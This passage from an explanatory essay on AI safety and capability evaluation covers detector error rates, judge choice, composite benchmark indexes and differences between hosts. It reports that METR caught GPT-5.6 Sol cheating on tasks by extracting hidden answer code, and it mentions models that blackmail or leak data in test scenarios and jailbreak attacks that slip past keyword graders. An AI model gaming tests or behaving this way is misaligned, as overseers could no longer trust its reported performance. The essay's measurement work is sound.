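Both bounds hold only for prompts like these. The tester wrote the 400 requests to ask for harmful help, not to draw out private data. Suppose Assistant A leaks personal data in 5% of its responses when someone deliberately tries to extract it. If the tester had made 400 such attempts, the chance of no flags would have been less than one in 100,000. Because none of the actual requests tried to extract data, zero flags was the likely result whether or not Assistant A has this weakness.

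"Tested for privacy" therefore claims more than the data support, because a reader would reasonably assume that someone had tried to make the model leak private information. The test shows only that a privacy detector with a sensitivity of 0.60 flagged none of the responses to 400 requests for harmful help.

A detector can flag nothing even when the prompts produce failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate checked 100 test conversations for failures and flagged none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three would put the gate's flag rate below 3%, but that limit doesn't apply to how often the agent made mistakes.

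Part of the problem was how the developers had connected the software. A model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never failed a conversation because of them. The gate only checked whether the agent had crashed, failed to respond or broken certain fixed rules. The judge's scoring form also had no category for errors such as losing track of the customer's cart, so the judge filed nearly all of those under "brand voice".

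The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct a result like this, because with no flags its numerator is *Sp* − 1, which is zero or negative however many defects there are. Only the human review showed that the agent had a problem.

### Several detectors at once

Adding detectors can also make a model look worse. Suppose five detectors each have a specificity of 0.99 and their mistakes are independent. If a response counts as flagged when any detector flags it, the chance that a harmless response gets flagged is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. In 400 harmless responses, that would be about 20 false alarms, compared with 4 from a single detector.

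The rule for combining the flags matters as much as the number of detectors. The table assumes that about 5 of Assistant A's 400 responses are harmful and that each of the five detectors has a sensitivity of 0.80.

| What counts as a flag | Expected flags in 400 | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original detector flags it | 8 | 2.0% |
| At least one of the five flags it | 24 | 6.1% |
| At least three of the five flag it | 5 | 1.2% |
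| All five flag it | 2 | 0.4% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these rates for the same responses. In this example, a majority vote comes closest to the true 1.3%, but this depends on the detectors making independent mistakes, because five detectors that make the same mistake will outvote one that is correct.

False alarms also accumulate when a tester collects many responses to each request and counts the request as a failure if any response gets a flag. If the detector has a specificity of 0.99, a request with 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. A keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successful attacks, while a model judge counted 25.

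Repeating requests is still worthwhile, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later attempt. But the tester has to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the repetition.

Vulnerability scanners combine many prompts with many detectors, so people can easily mistake their output for a general safety rating. The developers of garak, one such scanner, answer "No" in their documentation to the question of whether its results are scientifically valid. They explain that a higher pass rate is better, but that it isn't meaningful to compare scores from different probes (sets of prompts that each test for one kind of weakness).

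The scanner also offers calibrated scores, which compare a model's pass rate with those of a "bag" of recent models, according to garak's reference guide. A good calibrated score means that a model does well compared with the others, which may all be vulnerable. The confidence intervals account for detector error only when someone has measured the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Otherwise, garak treats the detector as perfect. The project publishes a format for recording these measurements, and the sample file in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* covers 38 detectors. "Passed a garak scan" is therefore a claim about particular probes and detectors, and garak's developers don't present it as more than that.

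### Changing only the judge

Researchers can estimate how much a score depends on the judge by saving a model's responses and grading them again with a different judge. Scores tend to differ most when the judges define success differently.

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models. One attack translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the answer back into English. A keyword rule, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A model judge that also accounted for how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back. The keyword rule had measured the absence of a refusal, so its results didn't support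 the broader claim that the attack succeeded.

Smaller changes, such as rewording a judge model's instructions, can also affect scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests were the most affected, probably because people disagree about when paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

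Changing only the judge model had a more moderate effect in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails. The study replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini as the judge and regraded the same stored responses. Across 60 experimental conditions, the attack-success rate fell by an average of 6.8 points, and the changes ranged from a 22-point fall to a 1-point rise.

In some tests the choice of judge hardly matters. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 15,822 responses from a safety test in Bengali. The overall attack-success rates were 53.6% and 50.0%, and the judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of these two judges graded the responses, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, since both judges could make the same mistakes.

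Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer who wanted the more resistant model would choose Haiku based on the first judge's results and Sonnet based on the second's.

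### Whether anyone checked the graders

Comparing judges with one another reveals disagreement, but deciding which one is right takes an independent standard, usually human judgment. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) audited how 55 papers on evaluating AI agents had checked their grading, and in 26 of them found no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Without that correction, a detector that never flags anything can appear to agree with people almost perfectly, as in the 98.75% example.

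That 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different failures. Five of the 55 also had no ratings to check. The count is fairly reliable, because Caban and three language models coded the papers independently and largely agreed on which ones reported such a measure.

Caban also examined five setups of well-known agent benchmarks and found no published comparison of the grader's verdicts with human judgments for any of them. Most use fixed rules, such as running a program's tests, which give the same verdict every time but can still be wrong. Caban's example is a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about France's capital, and so would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

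One of the five is SWE-bench. METR's study of its maintainers supplies some of the missing evidence, although it combines grading errors with rejections of working code.

When people check flagged responses, they may find many false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 responses to attacks, all flagged as harmful by one automated judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful (the text mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

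These results probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary responses, because the selection left out the obvious refusals. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the original judge missed, since people labelled only the responses it had flagged.

### When the detector looks for cheating

Some detectors determine which runs count. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

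METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same software setup. The estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
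|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model did the same work in each case. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives full credit for tasks it may have been unable to solve. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

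The standard method's result also depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any cheating it misses can count as a success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Someone who quotes "11.3 hours" without saying how cheating was scored leaves out a choice that changes the result far more than most differences between models would.

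### A filter that rejects everything

A filter can block every bad output by blocking everything. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, discuss an extreme result from BoundaryBench, their test of a system that checks a model's output before a business acts on it. They ran a small Qwen model 768 times, and the filter admitted none of its outputs. The software couldn't read 369 of them, and the other 399 didn't follow the required structure.

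The result shows that the filter stopped these badly formatted outputs. It provides no evidence that the filter can tell a correct answer from a false one, because no output got far enough to test that. A filter that rejects every output would have produced the same 0 out of 768. Spivey and Huang draw this conclusion themselves, and add that the result doesn't show how hard the tasks were.

To measure selectivity, a tester needs good outputs as well as bad ones. In a follow-up, Spivey and Huang used 512 artificial tasks and planted severe contradictions in 116 records. A revised filter caught all 116 and rejected none of 99 clean records. With a broader definition of "clean", it rejected 5 of 117, or 4.3%. By the rule of three, the filter could miss up to about 2.6% of contradictions like the planted ones. The follow-up didn't use a language model, so these figures don't show how the filter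 would handle a real model's mistakes.

Safety tests have the same weakness when they contain only harmful requests. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Benchmarks of useful work can also reward inaction. Caban cites a finding that do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

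### What makes another detector worth adding

Testers still have reason to use more than one detector. A detector for harmful instructions won't flag a leaked address, and reading every response is impractical in a large test. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found in the coffee-ordering agent fit no category on its judge's scoring form, so Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories. That would help only if the developers also connected the judge's findings to the gate.

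Extra detectors can also find faults in the test itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes scanners that search records of agents' work for signs that a benchmark is flawed. People then reviewed 742 of the records and graded each problem by severity, which separated flaws that affected the pass rate from those that didn't. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

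*Grading the Grader* (2026) recommends checking each automated metric against human labels on a representative sample, and reporting the check beside the metric. The sample has to include responses that the detector passed, since only those can show what it missed. This can take a lot of reading. If people read a random 100 of Assistant A's 392 unflagged responses and found nothing harmful, up to ten of the 392 could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. A tester can measure sensitivity with less effort by adding responses already known to be harmful, provided they resemble the ones the model produces.

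The prompts also have to give the model a chance to fail. To test Assistant A for privacy, the tester could write 400 prompts that each include an invented customer's records and an attempt to get the model to reveal them to someone else. If the detector still had a sensitivity of 0.60 on these leaks and flagged nothing, the bound on the leak rate would again be 1.25%, but it would now apply to deliberate attempts to extract private data.

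## Adding benchmarks: what a combined score means

Testers usually run several benchmarks and often combine the results into one number, a *composite score*. Suppose Assistant A's developer has three safety scores out of 100. The first is 98, the percentage of the 400 English requests that drew no flag. The second is 95, from a test of jailbreaks. The third is 60, from a test of whether Assistant A ignores malicious instructions hidden in documents. The average is 84.3.

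The developer then adds an easy test of whether Assistant A avoids insulting its users, and Assistant A scores 99. The average rises from 84.3 to 88.0, although Assistant A has not changed. Adding a test with a score of *x* to *n* tests with a mean of *m* changes the mean by (*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1), which here is (99 − 84.3) / 4, or about 3.7 points. The developer may have had a good reason to add the test, such as complaints about rudeness, but people may still read the increase as an improvement in the model.

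The name of the composite can make this worse, as it often becomes shorter and broader each time someone repeats it.

| Wording | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Mean of these four test scores: 88.0" | Accurate if the four tests and their scores appear beside it |
| "Safety benchmark average: 88.0" | Drops the list of tests, and with it the score of 60 |
| "Safety score: 88" | Treats four tests as a measure of safety in general, though none of them covers privacy |
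| "Assistant A is now safer" | Treats a change in the list of tests as a change in the model |

### How one public index is built

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted composite called the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for 25%.

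| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks carried out by typed commands | 10% |
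| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall, with credit for not making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

A combined score depends on which questions are included, as well as on how the benchmarks are weighted. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in each of five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the others would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. The subset separates strong models better, but its score is not the share of all CritPt problems that a model can solve.

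The tests also need a common scale. Most produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number based largely on how often judges prefer one model's work to another's. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000),

where "clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25, or 25 out of 100. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points out of 100, and with a 15% weight it adds 0.75 points to the index. A gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode adds the same amount. Nothing about business projects or software makes these two gains equal. They are equal because of the number 2000, and with 1000 in its place the Elo gain would be worth twice as much.

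Changing the weights in a combined score can move the total only slightly but still affect close rankings. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0 on version 5.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. In June 2026 the index weighted the corresponding categories at 34%, 24%, 24% and 18%, which would turn the same four scores into a total of 27.2. The difference is 1.2 points, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that same month that one point separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5. The total also doesn't show that Mistral's knowledge work score was about three times its science score, which would matter to a buyer who needs help with science.

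A combined score can also count questions that a model can't attempt properly. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include images. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't accept images only the text of those questions and grades them on all 1,000. A model that gets all 272 wrong loses up to 2.7 points on the index. That is reasonable if the index is supposed to reflect everything a user might need, but it penalises the model for a limitation that a user who works only with text would never notice.

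Other ways of handling missing results can produce much larger differences. If Assistant A's developer couldn't run the test with hidden instructions, averaging the other two original scores would give 96.5, while counting the missing test as zero would give 64.3.

Finally, the index changes over time. All nine of its tests entered the index in their present versions in September or October 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that in January 2026 top models scored 50 or below on the new version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, although the models hadn't become worse. Someone who compares index scores from different versions may be measuring the difference between two sets of tests.

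There are good reasons for these changes. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had dropped GPQA Diamond because the test was saturated, meaning the best models scored too high to be told apart. It had also doubled the share of the index based on private test material, to 40%, to make gaming harder. Scores on an index that never changed would be easier to compare over time, but the index would gradually stop distinguishing the models people want to compare.

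Artificial Analysis states that its Intelligence Index is mainly text-based and in English and may not apply directly to every use, but the index's name doesn't reflect these limits. The company also publishes indexes named after fields of work, such as Legal or Healthcare & Medical. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, these reweight existing tests by how often a field's tasks require each ability. For example, AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index. Reweighting can make a combined score more relevant to accountants, but it doesn't add any observations of accounting work.

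### Mean, minimum and the rules in between

An average lets a strong result compensate for a weak one. Gilda and Gilda object to this when one quality depends on another. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is a respectable-looking 0.79, but fluent and coherent writing is of little use if its statements are false. Reporting the minimum, 0.41, draws attention to the low factual accuracy.

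Between these two rules lies a family called the *ordered weighted average*, which Yager introduced in 1988. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍ₙ₎, and gives a weight to each position in the order:

OWA = Σ *w*ᵢ × *s*₍ᵢ₎, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. Gilda and Gilda describe each choice of weights by its pessimism,

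ρ = 1 − Σ (*n* − *i*) × *w*ᵢ / (*n* − 1),

which is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the minimum. The table applies three rules to Assistant A. The middle rule uses weights in the ratio 1:2:3 for three tests and 1:2:3:4 for four, which gives a pessimism of about 0.67 in both cases.

| Rule | Scores 98, 95, 60 | After adding 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Ordered weighted average (ρ ≈ 0.67) | 78.0 | 82.0 |
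| Minimum | 60 | 60 |

The middle rule gives lower totals than the mean, but adding the easy test raises its total slightly more, by 4.0 points compared with 3.7 for the mean. With four tests, the share of the weight that the middle rule puts on the worst score falls from 50% to 40%. The minimum is the only one of the three rules whose total doesn't change.

Gilda and Gilda want evaluators to declare how pessimistic their rule is, but evaluators have to publish the weights themselves, because ρ alone isn't enough to reproduce a score. With four tests, splitting the weight equally between the best and worst scores gives ρ = 0.5, the same ρ as the mean, and a total of 79.5. Splitting it equally between the two middle scores also gives ρ = 0.5, but a total of 96.5.

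Gilda and Gilda showed how much the rule can matter using HELM Lite, a Stanford University leaderboard that covers 54 models and ten scenarios, including mathematics, law, medicine and translation. They ranked the models by mean score and then by minimum score. No model was in the top five on both lists, and one model moved by 21 places. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89, so the choice of rule affected which model came first much more than it affected the general order.

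On HELM Capabilities, which has 22 models and five tests, four of the top five stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems.

### Whether the minimum is too harsh

A model that does extremely well on nine tests and poorly on the tenth gets the same minimum as a model that does poorly on all ten. Gilda and Gilda anticipate this complaint. They recommend the minimum as the default only when overestimating a model would be dangerous and when a failure on one test undermines the others, as false statements undermine coherence. For independent abilities, such as performance in English and in Spanish, they accept other rules.

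By that standard, the minimum is hard to justify for HELM Lite, because a model's weakness in translation doesn't make its answers to medical questions wrong. The comparison is good evidence that the aggregation rule can change which models win, but it doesn't show that the models with the highest minimum are better.

Using the minimum also relies on the idea of the weakest link, which concerns how certain a conclusion is. A benchmark score usually measures performance, not certainty, so Claude's 0.28 on Omni-MATH may be very reliable evidence that the model was bad at hard mathematics.

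When a use requires success on everything, the minimum score can be too high. Suppose every case presents Assistant A with all three of the original challenges, and it fails them 2%, 5% and 40% of the time. It can pass all three in at most 60% of cases, which is the minimum score. If no two failures occur in the same case, it passes all three in only 53%.

Another problem is that chance lowers the minimum score. If a model has a true success rate of 90% on each of ten 100-item tests, its lowest score will average about 85%, because one test is likely to go badly. Adding tests lowers the minimum further, so a minimum over twenty tests isn't comparable with a minimum over five.

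### A minimum across different scales

The HELM Lite comparison has a more basic problem, which is that its scores use different metrics. Gilda and Gilda report that the lowest results there include a 0.26 on WMT-14, a translation test scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Good translators word things differently, so even an excellent translation can score far below 1. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the top score is 0.86, which is the share of answers that are correct. The lower number on WMT-14 therefore doesn't show that models are worse at translation than at medicine.

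If BLEU is every model's lowest score, ranking by the minimum ranks the models on translation and ignores the other nine scenarios. Rescaling BLEU can then reverse the order. The example below uses invented scores for two models, first with raw BLEU and then with BLEU divided by 0.30, assumed to be the best result anyone has achieved.

| | Accuracy | Raw BLEU | Minimum | Rescaled BLEU | Minimum |
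|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Model Y wins with raw scores and Model X wins after rescaling, though neither model's work has changed. Reynolds notes more generally that putting measures on a scale from zero to one doesn't make a difference of 0.10 mean the same thing on each. Rescaling a test also affects a mean, because it changes how much that test contributes. But a mean still uses every score, whereas a minimum can discard nine of them because of a choice of units.

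A minimum across different measures is meaningful only if equal numbers represent something equivalent, such as the same probability of a serious failure. Evaluators who can't establish this can set a separate threshold for each test and report which ones the model meets. The law firm in Reynolds's example did this by requiring both a low defect rate and no untraceable citations, so it never had to decide how many defects one untraceable citation was worth.

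Some tests in the Intelligence Index already apply strict rules to individual tasks, where the scale problem doesn't arise. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks any of its guardrails. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets all of the task's criteria, of which there are about 13. GPT-6 Astra had the top score on GDP.pdf in September, with 33.2%. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get a similar score if its failures were independent, so a model with this low a score could still be giving answers that are mostly right.

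### What a stable average can hide

Averaging also loses information within a single benchmark. Suppose the developer rewrites Assistant A's system prompt and sends the 400 requests again. The detector flags 8 responses, as before, so the rate is still 2.0%. We can't tell from the rate whether the same 8 requests led to flagged responses both times.

The developer now considers adding a filter that blocks the 8 requests flagged in the first run. The filter would have prevented all 8 flags in the second run if the same requests drew them, and none if they came from different requests. The developer can't tell which from the two averages.

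Reynolds describes this with two quantities. Let δᵢ be the change in item *i*'s score between two conditions, and let *N* be the number of items. The net change is the average of the changes, and the *item instability* is the average of their sizes, ignoring direction:

*L* = Σ δᵢ / *N*, INS = Σ |δᵢ| / *N*.

If Assistant A's 8 flags move to 8 other requests, 16 of the 400 labels change, so the instability is 4% even though the net change is zero. Reynolds constructs three cases of 100 items each to show what these quantities can and can't detect.

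| Case | What happens | Net change | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No item changes | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | No item changes, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 in both conditions | 0 | 0 |

Here "loss" means how badly the system does on the outcome that matters in use. Instability shows what is happening in case B but can't distinguish A from C, because it doesn't count serious failures that stay the same. Someone who needs to know whether a system is dependable on every type of case has to look at how bad the worst items are as well as how far they moved.

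Reynolds then checks whether these differences are measurable, using simulated data with known answers. In a version of case C, the worst tenth of items had a true change of zero and an expected loss of 0.80. The estimated change was 0.0013 and the estimated loss was 0.7911. The simulation shows that the methods can distinguish stability from safety, but not how often real benchmarks contain such cases. Choosing the worst changes and measuring them on the same data exaggerates them, for the same reason that the lowest of ten scores tends to be too low. The simulation also illustrates how to avoid this, by using half of the trials to choose the items and the other half to measure them.

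There is some evidence that offsetting changes occur in practice. Reynolds cites data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median size of the net change was 0.7 percentage points, while the median instability was 6.8 points. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they aren't independent. Some of the instability may also be ordinary variation in the models' replies, which doesn't cancel out in that measure.

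Testers can avoid this loss by keeping the score for each item, even if the items themselves have to stay private.

### Tests that measure much the same thing

A combined score can look broad because it has many parts, even when the parts overlap. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. They compared several statistical descriptions of how the models' answers were related. One of the best had a general factor behind all six benchmarks and a separate factor for each. School grades often follow a similar pattern. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, but they also have particular strengths.

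The general factor rose consistently with model size. Hardy and colleagues found that BBH, a collection of 23 varied and difficult tasks, had little distinct signal left after accounting for the general factor. The factor specific to BBH showed no clear relationship with size or with any training method in the data. A leaderboard that adds BBH to the other five benchmarks therefore largely counts the general factor again.

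Two benchmarks with more clearly defined tasks added different information. These were IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, and a set of difficult mathematics problems. The factors specific to each were reliably related to how developers had trained the models. Some training choices were associated with better results on IFEval but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging IFEval and MuSR scores would partly cancel out a difference that a buyer might care about.

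Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone. The new ranking was similar to the leaderboard's overall, with a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% remained in that group. This makes the very top of the leaderboard poor evidence of general ability, though it doesn't prove that the leaderboard had the wrong winners, because the general factor excludes special strengths by design. The results are also specific to this collection of openly available models, many of which are modified copies of the same few originals.

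### Safety scores and general capability

Overlap is a particular concern when a composite has "safety" in its name. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability derived from models' results on many other tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, according to the team's post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The team warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". If a composite contains several benchmarks that correlate highly with capability, a more capable model will tend to get a higher "safety" score even if nobody has worked on safety.

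Later work suggests that the connection between safety scores and general capability depends heavily on what a test counts. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether the actions were unsafe. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Another score from the same answers, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16.

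The standard R-Judge score, F1, can be fairly high even when a model doesn't tell safe records from unsafe ones, and a composite that included it would have the same fault. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored.

General knowledge had no consistent relationship with behaviour either. More knowledgeable models did better on customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (correlation with safe behaviour −0.44). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, a change within the margin of error. The samples are small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18.

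Wang and colleagues also found that three tests ranked the same 18 models differently. The table shows four of the models. InjecAgent tests resistance to malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Higher scores mean safer behavior. The last column is a simple average, which Wang and colleagues don't calculate.

| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Average |
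|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen-2.5-72B have almost the same average, but Qwen did much better on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The tests measure different behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't regard disagreement between them as a fault. But it would be a mistake to treat any one test as a measure of overall safety.

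### When another benchmark adds breadth

Adding a benchmark widens the evidence if it includes cases, conditions or kinds of failure that the existing tests lack. The benchmark's title is a poor guide to whether it does. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds test items related to a described use. They ran it on about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites, searching for variations on the same skill, and had a language model judge how many of the top results were relevant.

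For writing a function in Python, 86.7% of the top search results were relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A composite "coding" score from these suites would therefore depend mostly on some languages and hardly at all on others. Adding another benchmark full of Python problems would not close that gap. These percentages don't measure each language's share of all items, and they depend on what the judge counted as relevant. A simple keyword search found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the search tool created it.

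Diddee and colleagues also tested eight models on different items that were supposedly about the same thing. Some models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near last on HellaSwag items about it, which ask a model to complete a passage. One of those passages was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and completing it requires little knowledge of the religion. Another topic, "solving puzzles", covered both counting coloured objects and helping someone with a crossword. An average over such items may therefore combine different skills, even though the items share a topic.

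Whether an overlapping test is worth adding depends on the claim. If the goal is to rank models, a test that always puts them in the same order as an existing test adds little. But two tests can rank models identically even when every model does worse on one of them. Suppose Assistant A and its rivals rank the same way on harmful requests in English and in Hindi, but all of them comply far more often in Hindi. The Hindi test would be redundant for choosing the safest model, but a claim that Assistant A refuses harmful requests in Hindi would need the Hindi result, reported separately from the average.

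## Adding providers: one model name, several systems

Until now, only the developer has served Assistant A. If the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, other companies can run the model on their own computers. Assistant A is then an *open-weight* model, and customers can buy access from several hosts. Every host advertises "Assistant A", but the 2.0% flag rate was measured only through the developer's API.

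### What can differ behind the name

A host has to make many choices that the weights don't settle, and it can change them later.

| What can differ | How it can move a score |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Some hosts round the weights to save memory. The rounding errors are small, but they can build up over a long answer and spoil the result |
| Prompt template | The template marks where each message begins and who wrote it. With a faulty one, the model may miss its instructions or fail to use a tool |
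| Tool handling | The host's software turns the model's text into an action, such as a search. If this goes wrong, the model fails the task even though it chose the right action |
| Output limit | A low limit cuts answers short, which can ruin a correct solution or end a harmful reply before there is anything to flag |
| Filters | A filter that blocks requests or replaces replies lowers the flag rate without any change to the model |
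| Surrounding software | An app may add a system prompt, web search or a memory of earlier chats, and any of these can raise or lower a score |
| Silent updates | The host can change the software or the model and keep the name, so an old score may describe a system that no longer exists |

### Three hosts

A tester now sends the same 400 requests to three hosts and runs the same detector on the responses.

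| Host | Flagged responses | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | 8 of 400 | 2.0% |
| Host B | 8 of 400 | 2.0% |
| Host C | 26 of 400 | 6.5% |
| All three pooled | 42 of 1,200 | 3.5% |

None of the three systems has a measured flag rate of 3.5%. Pooling also makes the figure look more precise than it is. The usual 95% confidence interval for 42 flags in 1,200 responses is 2.6% to 4.7%, and all three hosts' observed rates fall outside it. The pooled rate could describe the average request only if the hosts handle equal shares of the traffic. If Host C handled 80% of it, the average flag rate would be 5.6%.

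If Host C and the developer's API had the same underlying flag rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests. The tester therefore has good evidence that Host C differs, but no evidence about the cause. Host C may use a faulty template, or the other two may use a filter that it lacks.

The matching results for the developer's API and Host B are weaker evidence that those two are the same. With 8 flags each, their true rates could plausibly differ by about 2 percentage points in either direction, and the flags may have come from different requests. The tester hasn't measured a fourth host, so calling Assistant A "2% on all major hosts" would be a guess about that host and false about Host C.

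### Checking hosts against the developer

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases the weights of its Kimi K2 models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company complains that the model's performance is inconsistent across hosts and that customers have no easy way to check. It published a test to let them do so. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to running the test, the test replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model may call a tool, then compares the host's responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

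Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that on November 15, 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's API and 1,703, or 13% fewer, through another host, Fireworks. Some variation is normal because the model chooses its words partly at random, and it made 1,984 calls through Moonshot's own faster service, a difference of 26. But a gap of 255 is too large to be due to chance.

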